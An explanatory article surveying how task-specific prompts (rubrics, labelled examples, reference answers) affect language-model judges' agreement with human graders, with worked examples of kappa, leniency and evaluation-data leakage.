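# Task-specific prompts for language-model judges: labelled examples, reference answers and leakage from the evaluation data

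## What a judge prompt contains and how agreement is measured

Developers need to measure the quality of the summaries, translations and answers that language models write. Human graders are slow and expensive. Older automatic measures count the words that a text shares with a reference text, and they miss much of what makes an open-ended answer good or bad. Many developers therefore use a second language model to grade the text, which researchers call "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM is short for large language model). The second model is the judge, and the text it grades is the candidate response. The judge is usually a general-purpose model whose weights (the numbers learned in training) are left unchanged, so only the prompt makes it a judge.

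The user therefore has to decide what to put into that prompt. It can simply ask whether a response is good. It can also set out the standards of a particular task, show a few responses with the verdicts they should receive, or supply a correct answer for comparison. Each addition takes work and makes the judge more expensive to run, but is meant to bring the judge's verdicts closer to those people would give. Checking whether it does takes some care, partly because closeness can be measured in several ways and partly because people often use the same human verdicts both to build the prompt and to test it.

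### Four prompts for one response

A judge's verdict can be a score (on a scale of 1 to 5 or 1 to 10, for instance), a yes-or-no decision, a comparison of two responses or, more rarely, a choice from a longer list (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*). *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) points out that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems under test, but that a judge that scores responses one at a time may miss small differences between them.

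The simplest case is a judge that accepts or rejects. Suppose that the question is "At what temperature does water boil on the summit of Mount Everest?" and that the candidate response reads "Below 100 °C, because the air pressure is lower there." A bare instruction might look like this:

> Here is a question and a response to it. [Question and response.] Is the response good? Answer ACCEPT or REJECT.

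An instruction for the task adds a purpose and a standard. Such written criteria, with descriptions of the scores where there are scores, make up a rubric:

> You are marking a school physics quiz. Accept a response only if it answers the question completely and its facts are right. Ignore style and length. [Question and response.] Answer ACCEPT or REJECT.

The same prompt with one labelled example, that is, a response together with the verdict it should receive:

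> You are marking a school physics quiz. Accept a response only if it answers the question completely and its facts are right. Ignore style and length. For example, a pupil answered the question "How long does sunlight take to reach the Earth?" with "Several minutes, because the Sun is so far away." The right verdict is REJECT. [Question and response.] Answer ACCEPT or REJECT.

And the task instruction with a reference answer in place of the example:

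> You are marking a school physics quiz. Accept a response only if it answers the question completely and its facts are right. Ignore style and length. A correct answer is "About 70 °C." [Question and response.] Answer ACCEPT or REJECT.

A labelled example shows a judge how to apply the grading standard, while a reference answer gives it the correct answer. The sunlight example contains no information about Mount Everest, but it shows that a true but vague response does not answer "completely", even with a sound explanation. The reference answer gives the boiling point but not how precise a response must be, so a generous judge could pass "below 100 °C", which is consistent with 70 °C. If the candidate response were "About 80 °C" instead, a judge that does not know the boiling point could find the error from the reference answer but not from the sunlight example.

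A single labelled example can give both kinds of help. If the labelled example had been the response "About 70 °C" to the Everest question itself, with the verdict ACCEPT, it would have given the judge the fact as well as the standard. An example that answers the same question as the response being judged is called a same-source example. A zero-shot prompt has no examples, a one-shot prompt has one and a few-shot prompt has a handful.

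Published prompts have the same parts. The default comparison prompt of Zheng and colleagues tells the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, whether the task is a travel blog or an algebra problem. Their prompt for mathematics narrows the list to correctness and helpfulness, adds a reference answer and tells the judge to begin by comparing both responses with it. The two prompts therefore differ in more than the reference answer, and the same problem complicates any claim that a single change to a prompt produced a gain.

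### Agreement, correlation and kappa

A judge stands in for human graders, so the natural test is to have people grade some of the same responses. Their verdicts are called human labels. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, in which evaluators collect several human ratings for each item, merge them into a single label, and calculate percent agreement, the share of items on which the judge matches that label.

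When the verdicts are scores, researchers often report a correlation instead. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the judge's scores rise and fall with the human ones. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the relation fits a straight line, while Spearman's compares only the rank order. Neither measures whether the scores are the same, so a judge that scores every response exactly two points lower than people do correlates perfectly with them even though none of its scores match theirs.

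Percent agreement has a different weakness, which is that two graders will agree fairly often by luck. Suppose that people and a judge each go through 100 responses, with this result:

| | People accept | People reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Judge rejects | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 80 responses, so observed agreement is 0.80. But a judge that accepted 60% of responses at random, without reading any, would join people in accepting 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of them and in rejecting 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. That makes 0.52 by chance alone. Cohen's kappa takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was available beyond chance:

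κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58

A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all items deserve the same verdict. *AdversaBench* (2026), a system that provokes language models into failures and has several judges confirm them, reports an extreme case, although the comparison is between two judges rather than between a judge and people. One judge passed 3% of the items and the other passed 10%. They agreed on 87% of items, but chance agreement was also about 87%, so kappa was −0.053.

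Researchers have responded to this in opposite ways. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its validation sets are lopsided by design, and reports raw agreement alongside two alternatives, Gwet's AC1 and PABAK. (For two possible verdicts, PABAK fixes chance agreement at one half, which would give 0.60 in the worked example.) *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), a study of chatbot replies to users with signs of psychosis, uses kappa because its labels were likely to be lopsided. Its three judges scored 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56 against the human consensus. Both choices are defensible, because on lopsided data percent agreement gives a high score to a judge that always gives the common verdict, while kappa depends on a few rare items and can change greatly when one or two of them change.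 Publishing the four counts is safest, since readers can then compute either measure.

A judge can look much better on one measure of agreement than on another. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of comparisons that Zheng and colleagues built from 80 questions and the votes of 58 human graders. The judge with the highest kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the human verdict 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can't explain all of it. With three possible verdicts (first response better, second better, tie) and a chance rate of one third, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77. Their percentage also leaves out the items that people called ties, which probably explains much of the remaining gap.

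In the original MT-Bench study, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people on first-turn questions 85% of the time when ties were excluded and 66% when they were included. Correcting the 66% for chance agreement gives a kappa of about 0.49, close to those Norman and colleagues report. A percentage from one study and a kappa from another may therefore differ in the items they cover as well as in the formula.

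### Equal agreement, different leniency

Neither percent agreement nor kappa records the direction of a judge's errors. Here are two judges, each set against people who accept 60 of 100 responses:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 60 | 40 |
| Judge accepts, people reject | 20 | 0 |
| Judge rejects, people accept | 0 | 20 |
| Both reject | 20 | 40 |
| Percent agreement | 80% | 80% |
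| Kappa | 0.55 | 0.62 |

Judge A accepts half of the 40 responses that people reject, a tendency called leniency. Judge B accepts none of them but rejects a third of the responses that people accept. A new prompt that made Judge A behave like Judge B would leave percent agreement unchanged, because it would replace each error with one of the opposite kind. For a judge that screens medical advice, that change would be a large improvement.

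In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) gave thirteen judge models reference answers and had them mark nine other models' answers to trivia questions. They model a judge as giving the right verdict with some fixed probability. In the remaining cases, it marks the answer correct with a probability they call leniency bias. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3 70B both gave the right verdict with an estimated probability of 0.87, but their leniency biases were 0.69 and 0.90. *AdversaBench* uses "leniency" more loosely, for the share of all items that a judge passes. By that measure, a judge can count as lenient just because it receives good responses, so leniency figures from different studies aren't directly comparable.

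How much a judge's bias matters depends on what the judge is used for. If it has to estimate the share of a model's answers that are correct, leniency inflates the estimate. Thakur and colleagues found that even judges with more than 90% agreement could give a model a score over 10 points away from the human one. If the judge only has to rank models, a bias that favours all of them equally has little effect. The small model Mistral 7B was lenient (0.87) and agreed only moderately with people on single answers, with a Scott's pi of 0.66. Scott's pi is a measure related to kappa, which Thakur and colleagues adopted after criticism of kappa. Yet Mistral 7B's ranking of the nine models had a correlation of 0.98 with the human ranking. A high correlation between rankings is therefore weak evidence about a judge's verdicts on individual responses.

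### When people disagree with each other

A judge's agreement with people is hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree with each other. On the trivia questions, individual graders matched the majority verdict 98.5% of the time, so a judge with 90% agreement is clearly worse than a person. On MT-Bench, where judges choose the better of two chatbot answers, two people agreed on only 81% of first-turn comparisons, excluding ties, so GPT-4's 85% agreement with people is at the human level.

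GPT-4 could agree with people more often than they agree with each other without being a better judge. If three graders split two to one on every item, two of them picked at random agree a third of the time, while a judge that always sides with the majority agrees with a random grader two thirds of the time. Zheng and colleagues interpret their result in much this way, as a sign that GPT-4's judgments match those of most people.

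Some disagreement comes from carelessness, but some arises because the criteria allow more than one answer. A comment may be toxic on one reasonable reading and harmless on another. Guerdan and colleagues call this rating indeterminacy. The usual rating form requires a single verdict, so a grader who finds both reasonable must still choose one. If people tend to choose "toxic" in these cases and the judge tends to choose "harmless", the comparison counts the judge's reasonable verdicts as errors. A second judge that happens to choose as people do will show higher agreement, even if it is no better on the clear cases. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) found that language models can give nuanced assessments of divisive questions in free text but tend to take a side when they act as judges, which is some evidence that they do favour one verdict when more than one is reasonable.

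Guerdan and colleagues propose letting raters mark every verdict they consider reasonable. Across 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models, the judges selected by standard validation performed, in the worst case, 31% worse than those selected by their method. The study's first version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), reported a worst case of 34%, from five models and a single collection of online comments. The results also matter for choosing prompts, because the prompt that agrees best with single-choice labels may be the one that picks the most popular verdict when several are reasonable.

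### Leakage

Leakage occurs when information from the items used to score a judge gets into the judge's prompt or influences the choice of prompt. Measured agreement then overstates the agreement to expect on new responses. The usual protection is to score the judge on a held-out set of labelled items that played no part in writing or choosing the prompt.

Preference leakage raises the score of the system being judged, whereas leakage from the evaluation data raises the judge's own score. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, use the term for cases where the judge is related to the model that generated a system's training data. The two may be the same model, one may be descended from the other, or they may belong to the same family. They trained small "student" models on responses from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3, then had those three models judge the students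 in pairs. Their score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student, averaged over both students. It reached 37.1% for one pairing of GPT-4o with Gemini, but stayed between −1.5% and 2.3% for GPT-4o with Llama, so the effect depends heavily on which models are paired. Preference leakage can occur even with an untuned zero-shot prompt, so keeping the human labels out of the prompt does not prevent it.

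## Experiments that change the instructions

If one judge grades the same responses under two sets of instructions, and the human labels stay fixed, any change in its agreement with those labels must come from the instructions or from chance. In some studies of this kind, a detailed rubric hardly improves agreement over a one-line request, while in others it improves agreement more than any other part of the prompt. Much of the difference seems to depend on how well the judge could already guess the standard that people applied.

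### What a rubric adds to a bare request

Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, compared prompts of increasing detail on eight datasets. People had scored the texts in them for 34 qualities, from the fluency of a news summary to the surprise in a story. The generic prompt asked for the quality of a response on a scale from 1 (bad) to 5 (very good). The next prompt added only the name of the quality, such as "Logicality". The full rubric added a definition and a description of each score, so that a story full of absurdities would get 1 for logicality. These are the average Pearson correlations with the human scores for five of the judges:

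| Judge | Generic prompt | Quality named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

For GPT-4 Turbo, naming the quality raised the correlation by 0.054, and adding the rest of the rubric raised it by another 0.001. Even the 0.054 overstates the benefit of the more specific prompt. A judge with the generic prompt isn't told whether people were scoring fluency or surprise, so it has to match several different sets of human scores with one general assessment. The rubric's text helped the small Llama model more, but it made Phi-3 worse.

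The full rubric did help on some datasets, though the averages don't show it. On TheNextChapter, a collection of generated stories, the correlation rose from 0.273 when the prompt only named the quality to 0.340 with the full rubric. On Roscoe, where people had checked worked reasoning for faults such as a missing step, it rose from 0.349 to 0.392. The correlation barely changed on the news summaries of SummEval (0.369 to 0.376) and stayed at 0.426 on the conversations of Topical-Chat. Murugadoss and colleagues conclude that full rubrics help with unusual criteria. That makes sense, since a language model's training data includes many discussions of fluent prose, whereas a five-point scale of absurdity is a convention of the people who built one dataset.

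Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, worked in the opposite direction and removed parts from a complete prompt. They used BiGGen-Bench, a benchmark with hand-written criteria for its individual tasks. The complete prompt contained a reference answer and the criteria, which consist of a general standard and a description of each score from 1 to 5. The judges scored every response five times, and the correlations below are for the average of the five scores:

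| Prompt contains | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.666 | 0.641 |
| Criteria only | 0.638 | 0.581 |
| Reference answer only | 0.591 | 0.555 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.346 |

Removing the criteria lowered GPT-4o's result by 0.075 when the prompt kept the reference answer and by 0.151 when it had none. Llama's result fell by 0.086 and 0.235, respectively. The criteria and the reference answer evidently overlap, presumably because a good answer already shows much of what the criteria describe. Adding a rubric will therefore help less when the prompt already has a reference answer than when it is a bare request.

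The 0.151 is also much larger than the 0.055 that GPT-4 Turbo gained in Murugadoss and colleagues' work when the full rubric replaced the generic prompt. The comparison is loose because the models and datasets differ, but BiGGen-Bench's criteria are task-specific and harder to guess than the meaning of "fluency".

Prompts that described only scores 1 and 5 produced scores that correlated with human scores at least as well as those from prompts that described all five. Yamauchi and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o should reason step by step before giving a score. With the complete prompt, reasoning made almost no difference (0.666 with it, 0.664 without), but with neither criteria nor a reference answer, it raised the correlation from 0.422 to 0.487. Reasoning seems to make up for some missing instructions and to add little when they are present. Without changing the prompt, averaging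 five sampled scores instead of taking the model's single most likely output raised the correlation from 0.635 to 0.666, as much as adding the reference answer did.

### Ten newer judges and three levels of detail

Both of those studies used judges from 2024. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The ten included GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

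One part of the experiment concerned the sentiment and toxicity of single sentences. The language model Grok 4.1 wrote 600 sentences for sentiment and 600 for toxicity. People rated them from 1 to 7, with ten raters per sentence for sentiment and fifteen for toxicity. Vaugrante and Hagendorff set aside 99 of the sentiment sentences and 79 of the toxicity sentences as a source of labelled examples, and scored the judges on the other 501 and 521, so no judge's prompt included the human rating of a sentence it was scored on.

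They wrote the instructions at three levels of detail:

- The base prompt stated the task and the scale in a sentence or two.
- The short in-context prompt had fuller instructions and three labelled examples.
- The long in-context prompt described every point on the scale, and added scoring principles, a procedure for reasoning and more examples.

Each model used each prompt with four scales (1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100), which made 120 judges for each task. Vaugrante and Hagendorff converted all scores to the 1–7 scale and measured agreement with the average human rating using Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but can count a small difference between ratings as less disagreement than a large one.

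For sentiment, alpha was between 0.963 and 0.964 with all three prompts. For toxicity, it rose from 0.910 with the base prompt to 0.916 with the short one and 0.941 with the long one. The average error per sentence fell from 0.68 to 0.50 points for toxicity and from 0.39 to 0.36 for sentiment.

Raters also agreed less about toxicity (an alpha of 0.68) than about sentiment (0.86), which may explain why the longer prompt helped with toxicity. A judge can recognise an insult without knowing whether these raters would give it a 4 or a 6, and the examples provide that information. One example gives a 4 to a sentence that calls Southerners too slow and polite to get things done, a score that a judge could hardly work out from the word "toxic".

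Some of the benefit came from repairing a bad choice of scale. On the scale from −3 to 3, judges rated sentences as much too toxic, probably because zero looks "neutral" but is the middle of the toxicity range. With all four scales included, the average size of a judge's overall bias fell from 0.21 points with the base prompt to 0.12 with the long one. Without the −3 to 3 scale, it fell from 0.14 to 0.11. The errors on individual sentences depended less on that scale, since changing the prompt shifted them by an average of 0.12 points with it included and 0.10 without it. A developer could get part of the improvement by choosing a different scale, at no extra cost.

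Each more detailed prompt added both rules and labelled examples, so the experiment can't show whether the gain on toxicity came from the rules, the examples or the combination.

### Stricter verdicts at the same accuracy

In the other part of the experiment, the judges marked answers right or wrong. Vaugrante and Hagendorff took 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many disciplines, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro answer them. Every judge saw the question, the response and the verified correct answer. The ten models used the three levels of prompt at two settings of reasoning effort, which made 60 judges. (Less reasoning effort changed neither their accuracy nor their leniency noticeably.)

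Average accuracy was 96.6% with the base prompt, 96.8% with the short one and 96.0% with the long one. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors that are wrongful acceptances. Leniency was 81.3% with the base prompt, 73.3% with the short one and 52.4% with the long one.

Such a share can fall because a judge accepts fewer wrong answers or because it rejects more right ones. The published error counts make it possible to work out how much each contributed:

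| Prompt | Errors in 12,000 verdicts | Wrongful acceptances | Wrongful rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 406 | 330 | 76 |
| Short in-context | 386 | 283 | 103 |
| Long in-context | 475 | 249 | 226 |

With the long prompt, the judges together made 81 fewer wrongful acceptances than with the base prompt, but 150 more wrongful rejections. For some judges, "leniency" fell only because wrongful rejections rose. GPT-5.6 Terra made 22 wrongful acceptances with each prompt, but its wrongful rejections rose from 9 to 56, so its leniency fell from 71% to 28%.

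The labels make it hard to tell how many of these rejections were really mistakes. When at least 90% of the 60 judges agreed on an item, Vaugrante and Hagendorff used the majority verdict as the label. They labelled only the other 47 items by hand. A judge that disagreed with a majority of at least 90% was therefore counted as wrong, even if its verdict was correct. About 125 of the 150 additional wrongful rejections were on the 124 items where the majority reached 90% but was not unanimous.

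Under the long prompt, the judge must also check the reasoning in a response and reject the response for a single critical error, even if the final answer looks plausible. A judge that followed this rule would reject a correct answer with a faulty derivation, and that rejection might be scored as an error against the majority label. On the 47 items that people resolved, accuracy was higher with the long prompt (66.3%) than with the base prompt (61.8%), but prompt detail had no statistically significant effect there.

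These judges already had the correct answer, so the instructions could do little to help them identify correct responses, but could still change how strictly they treated doubtful ones. Changing the model affected leniency more than changing the prompt. Across all prompts, leniency ranged from 41% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 97% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which was grading responses from another Gemini model.

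### Splitting one verdict into several

A rubric can also divide a broad question into narrower ones. Developers of search engines, for example, need to know whether each retrieved passage is relevant to a query. In *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments*, Farzi and Dietz (2025) had a judge grade each passage from 0 to 3 on four criteria, with a separate call for each: how precisely it answers the query, whether it is about the same subject, how much of it deals with the query and whether it gives useful background. A final prompt then combined the four grades into one relevance label.

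With Llama 3 8B as the judge, these labels ranked search systems almost exactly as human labels did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.994 on Farzi and Dietz's main dataset. But three single-prompt methods reached 0.975, 0.987 and 0.989 with the same model, and Farzi and Dietz treat differences of up to 0.005 as ties. The prompt about the subject of the passage reached 0.994 by itself. Splitting the question improved little on the best of the simpler prompts, at least for ranking systems with this model and dataset, and took more than five times as long as one of them.

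The labels for individual passages were much less accurate. Only 39% matched the human label exactly, and kappa was 0.3 for distinguishing irrelevant passages from all others. The judge was off by two or more points on the four-point scale in 1,009 of 4,412 cases, and 92.2% of these errors were too generous. People had called 1,994 passages irrelevant, and the judge agreed on only 771 of them. The judge's leniency towards every system left the ranking nearly intact, as with Mistral 7B on trivia questions. Farzi and Dietz compare their method with single prompts by ranking, which doesn't show whether the four criteria made the judge more or less lenient towards individual passages.

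Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) used significance tests to examine this kind of division in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B scored school essays for qualities such as organisation and word choice, using the original rubric in one call, a separate call for each quality, or separate calls with an edited rubric that added context and three scored essays. The study measured agreement between human and model scores with Kendall's tau, which compares how often two raters put a pair of texts in the same order with how often they put it in opposite orders.

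The results depended on the judge. For word choice on one essay topic, GPT-4o's tau was 0.439 in a single call, 0.452 with separate calls and 0.554 with the edited rubric. Llama's was 0.527, 0.547 and 0.507, so the extra context and essays lowered it. For the content of essays on another topic, the edited rubric had almost no effect even on GPT-4o, whose tau went from 0.696 in a single call to 0.698. The edited rubric added context and examples together, so their effects can't be separated, as with the long prompt of Vaugrante and Hagendorff.

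The rubric for their other dataset, InfoBench, breaks each instruction given to a model into specific yes-or-no questions about whether the response obeyed it. GPT-4o reached a tau of 0.536 when it gave one rating from 1 to 5 using a general rubric, but 0.464 when it answered the specific questions in separate calls. This isn't a clean comparison, because the human labels also changed from ratings to yes-or-no answers.

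A cleaner result comes from changing the prompt's format while keeping the criteria the same. When GPT-4o answered all the questions in one call, tau dropped to 0.167 against the same yes-or-no labels. Huynh and colleagues found that the judges were lenient in this format, with answers that leaned heavily towards "yes".

### Clearer to judges, no closer to people

Developers may also rewrite a rubric clause when several judges disagree about it, suspecting that it has more than one reading. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested whether clarifying such clauses helps. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance and used five current judges: Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

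The experiments began with the annotation guidelines of three human-labelled datasets: news summaries (SummEval), medical conversations (HealthBench) and everyday dialogue (USR). An editor model split each guideline into clauses and rewrote those on which the judges disagreed most. To some of these it added examples on which all five judges had agreed. As a control, the editor did the same to an equal number of other clauses. The procedure never used the human labels, so repeated tuning against them can't have inflated the measured agreement.

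On the news summaries, clarifying the contested clauses made the five judges agree more with one another, raising Krippendorff's alpha by 0.069, while editing the control clauses had little effect. Agreement with the human experts did not improve (tau changed by −0.007, 95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021), and there was no detectable improvement on the other datasets either. On all three datasets, agreement with people was slightly lower after editing the contested clauses than after editing the control clauses, although every interval included zero. Rewriting the whole rubric once, without any information about disagreements, also made no detectable difference.

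The added text came from different sources in the two studies, which may explain why this result differs from the gain on toxicity. Vaugrante and Hagendorff put sentences with human ratings into their longer prompts, which gave the judges some information about how those people used the scale. Han and Kim added a model's interpretation of the guideline and examples that other models had labelled. If the models share a misunderstanding of what people meant, this kind of clarification will spread it. More detail should therefore help with a subjective criterion mainly when it comes from people, although no experiment here tests the source of the detail on its own.

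*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives further evidence that judges can share a standard that people do not. It compares rubrics on a set of answers to questions about culture, with the same five judges and three human raters throughout. On a rubric for task quality, the correlation between judges and people was 0.418, or 88% of the correlation among the people themselves. On two subjective rubrics, it was only 58% and 66% of the human level. The same judges can therefore be close to the human level on one question about a response and far below it on another. The comparison doesn't measure the effect of better wording, because the human ratings also changed with the rubric.

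### Standards that contradict the judge's own

Rewriting a judge's instructions should help most when an organisation's standard differs from the judge's default. Rules about unsafe content are an example, since a request about alcohol may be acceptable in one country but not in another. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini et al., 2026) tested 13 judges on such rules. Its main dataset has 779 items in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. Annotators recorded each item's topic and severity, so the researchers could recalculate the correct verdict for any policy.

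The judges were about as accurate with an ordinary safety policy in the prompt as with no policy, with a difference of at most 0.02 on every dataset. The policy probably added nothing new because it resembled the ones the models' developers had trained them on.

Alloula and colleagues then changed the policy. In one version, every mention of self-harm counted as safe and every mention of sexual content counted as unsafe. In another, any mention of a sensitive topic counted as unsafe, even neutral information. The judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts, but changed about 5% on average.

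When the policy declared only ball sports unsafe, most judges applied this unfamiliar rule to texts about sport with more than 95% accuracy. The models had difficulty when the instructions contradicted what they had learned about safety. Replacing "unsafe" and "safe" with "category 1" and "category 2", so that the same policies were described as a sorting task, more than doubled the number of verdicts that changed.

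More changes did not always mean more correct verdicts. On user requests in the multilingual set, under the policy that reversed the rules for self-harm and sexual content, the neutral labels raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on safe and on unsafe items) from 57.5% to 68.1%. Under the stricter policy, with the models' responses included, they lowered it from 68.4% to 49.4%, which is no better than guessing. Neutral wording therefore needs testing against human labels before use.

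The judges applied new facts more readily than new standards. On 194 English items that contained slang or events from after July 2024, a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the average F1 score, which balances missed unsafe items against false alarms, by 0.06. Similar explanations of regional terms in the multilingual set gave no consistent benefit, probably because most of the models could already interpret the terms. Alloula and colleagues also found that judges changed their verdicts more often on items with rare words, where they had less prior knowledge.

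A judge can ignore a local policy and still get a high overall agreement score. If the policy and the judge's default standard give different verdicts on 15% of items, a judge that applies its default perfectly will still score 85%. To find out whether a rewritten prompt has taught the judge the policy, a developer has to look separately at the items where the two differ.

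## Experiments that add labelled examples

Several of the longer prompts described above mixed labelled examples with rules. Other studies add examples without changing the instructions. In these studies, examples often make a judge's verdicts more stable, but on average bring them little closer to human verdicts. Agreement with people rises sharply on some tasks and falls sharply on others.

### More consistent, but no closer to people

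A judge that compares two responses may favour whichever comes first. To measure this position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn MT-Bench question twice, then showed the two similar answers to a judge in both orders. They called the judge consistent on a pair if it gave the same verdict both times.

They then added three examples to the prompt: one in which the first response was better, one in which the second was better, and one tie. The examples used questions resembling those in MT-Bench, apparently not the scored questions themselves, and GPT-4 rather than people supplied the verdicts. These are the percentages of pairs without and with the examples:

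| Judge | Consistent | Favours the first answer | Favours the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8 → 63.7 | 75.0 → 21.2 | 0.0 → 11.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2 → 55.0 | 50.0 → 16.2 | 1.2 → 28.7 |
| GPT-4 | 65.0 → 77.5 | 30.0 → 10.0 | 5.0 → 12.5 |

All three judges became more consistent, although GPT-3.5 switched from favouring the first answer to favouring the second. But GPT-4 agreed with the human votes on MT-Bench about as often with the examples as without them. The examples also made each call four times as expensive, so Zheng and colleagues kept the zero-shot prompt for their main experiments.

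Consistency measures whether a judge gives the same verdict when the order of the answers is swapped, so it can rise while agreement with human votes stays the same. If two answers are about equally good, a judge might pick whichever comes first. Its two verdicts then contradict each other, which Zheng and colleagues count as a tie. If the labelled examples lead the judge to call a tie in both orders, it becomes consistent, but the recorded verdict is still a tie, so agreement doesn't change. A judge that always prefers the longer answer is also consistent, even where people prefer the shorter one.

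The two tests also used different pairs of answers. The consistency test used answers of nearly equal quality, whereas the human votes covered answers from six models, some much weaker than others. When GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B, it was consistent on 98.8% of pairs without any examples, so adding examples could hardly improve consistency on pairs like these.

### One example for each label

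A more direct test measures a judge's agreement with people before and after human-labelled examples are added to its prompt. Van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) did this in *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* on 29 tasks, including grading summaries, translations, worked reasoning and replies to medical questions. For each label a judge could give, they added one example on which the human raters had agreed.

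Accuracy against the human labels rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points for Claude 3 Sonnet and 1.1 points for Mixtral 8x7B, and fell by 1.4 points for Llama 3 70B. The results for individual tasks varied far more than these averages suggest:

| Task | Claude 3 Sonnet | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency of summaries (SummEval) | 4.5 → 35.6 | 3.3 → 8.9 | 2.6 → 4.6 |
| Factual consistency of summaries (SummEval) | 83.6 → 75.0 | 68.8 → 12.0 | 68.8 → 36.6 |
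| Relevance of summaries (SummEval) | 37.3 → 25.6 | 31.3 → 1.9 | 41.3 → 37.8 |
| Coherence of reasoning (e-SNLI) | 84.7 → 83.7 | 39.4 → 86.3 | 73.6 → 77.8 |
| Type of medical reply | 5.6 → 8.6 | 11.0 → 11.6 | 5.6 → 10.2 |

Claude's average gain came entirely from one task, judging the fluency of summaries. Without that task, its average accuracy would have fallen by about 0.3 points. Mixtral gained 47 points on one task and lost 57 on another. Examples can therefore have large effects on individual tasks even when the average change is near zero, and developers can't assume those effects will be good.

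Van den Burg and colleagues chose examples on which all raters agreed, which may have limited the examples' value. Such responses are likely to be clear cases, which give little information about where one label ends and the next begins.

They repeated the experiment with ten random splits into training and test items, but they don't say which part the examples in the prompt came from. If some came from the test items, the overlap would normally make examples look more useful than they are, so it gives no reason to doubt the finding that the average gain was small.

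### From five examples to 128

One example per label may be too few, and models can now read prompts long enough to hold many more. In *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o up to 128 examples and had it score Llama 3 70B's solutions to school mathematics problems on a scale of 1 to 10. The examples came from the training part of the problem set and the 200 scored items came from the test part, so the two didn't overlap.

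Without examples, GPT-4o gave a different score on nearly half of the items when it graded them a second time. Its scores became more consistent as the number of examples grew. But the scores and explanations in the examples came from GPT-4o's own earlier zero-shot grading, so adding more could make it reproduce that grading more consistently without bringing its scores closer to a human standard.

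Song and colleagues tested quality by having GPT-4o compare evaluations it had written with and without examples, and it judged those written with many examples to be better. They did not compare the scores with human labels, arguing that high consistency is enough because earlier research had found that GPT-4 agrees well with people. The MT-Bench result is a reason to doubt this, because there the examples made GPT-4 more consistent without changing its agreement with people.

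Accuracy did rise with the number of examples in Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026), *Noise-Response Calibration*. Their models had to predict the labels in existing datasets, mostly tables of measurements from a public repository for machine learning, and all examples came from the training split. The table gives the average score across datasets, which is accuracy for the classification tasks:

| Model | No examples | 5 | 10 | 20 |
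|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.483 | 0.509 | 0.514 | 0.523 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.412 | 0.435 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.486 | 0.503 | 0.509 | 0.515 |

All three models gained between 0.029 and 0.040, and more than half of each gain came from the first five examples. Predicting a flower's species from its measurements is quite unlike grading a response, though Khomiakov and Frellsen call the models judges. The examples may be a model's only way to learn how a column of numbers relates to the label, whereas it has already learned a good deal about what makes a summary fluent.

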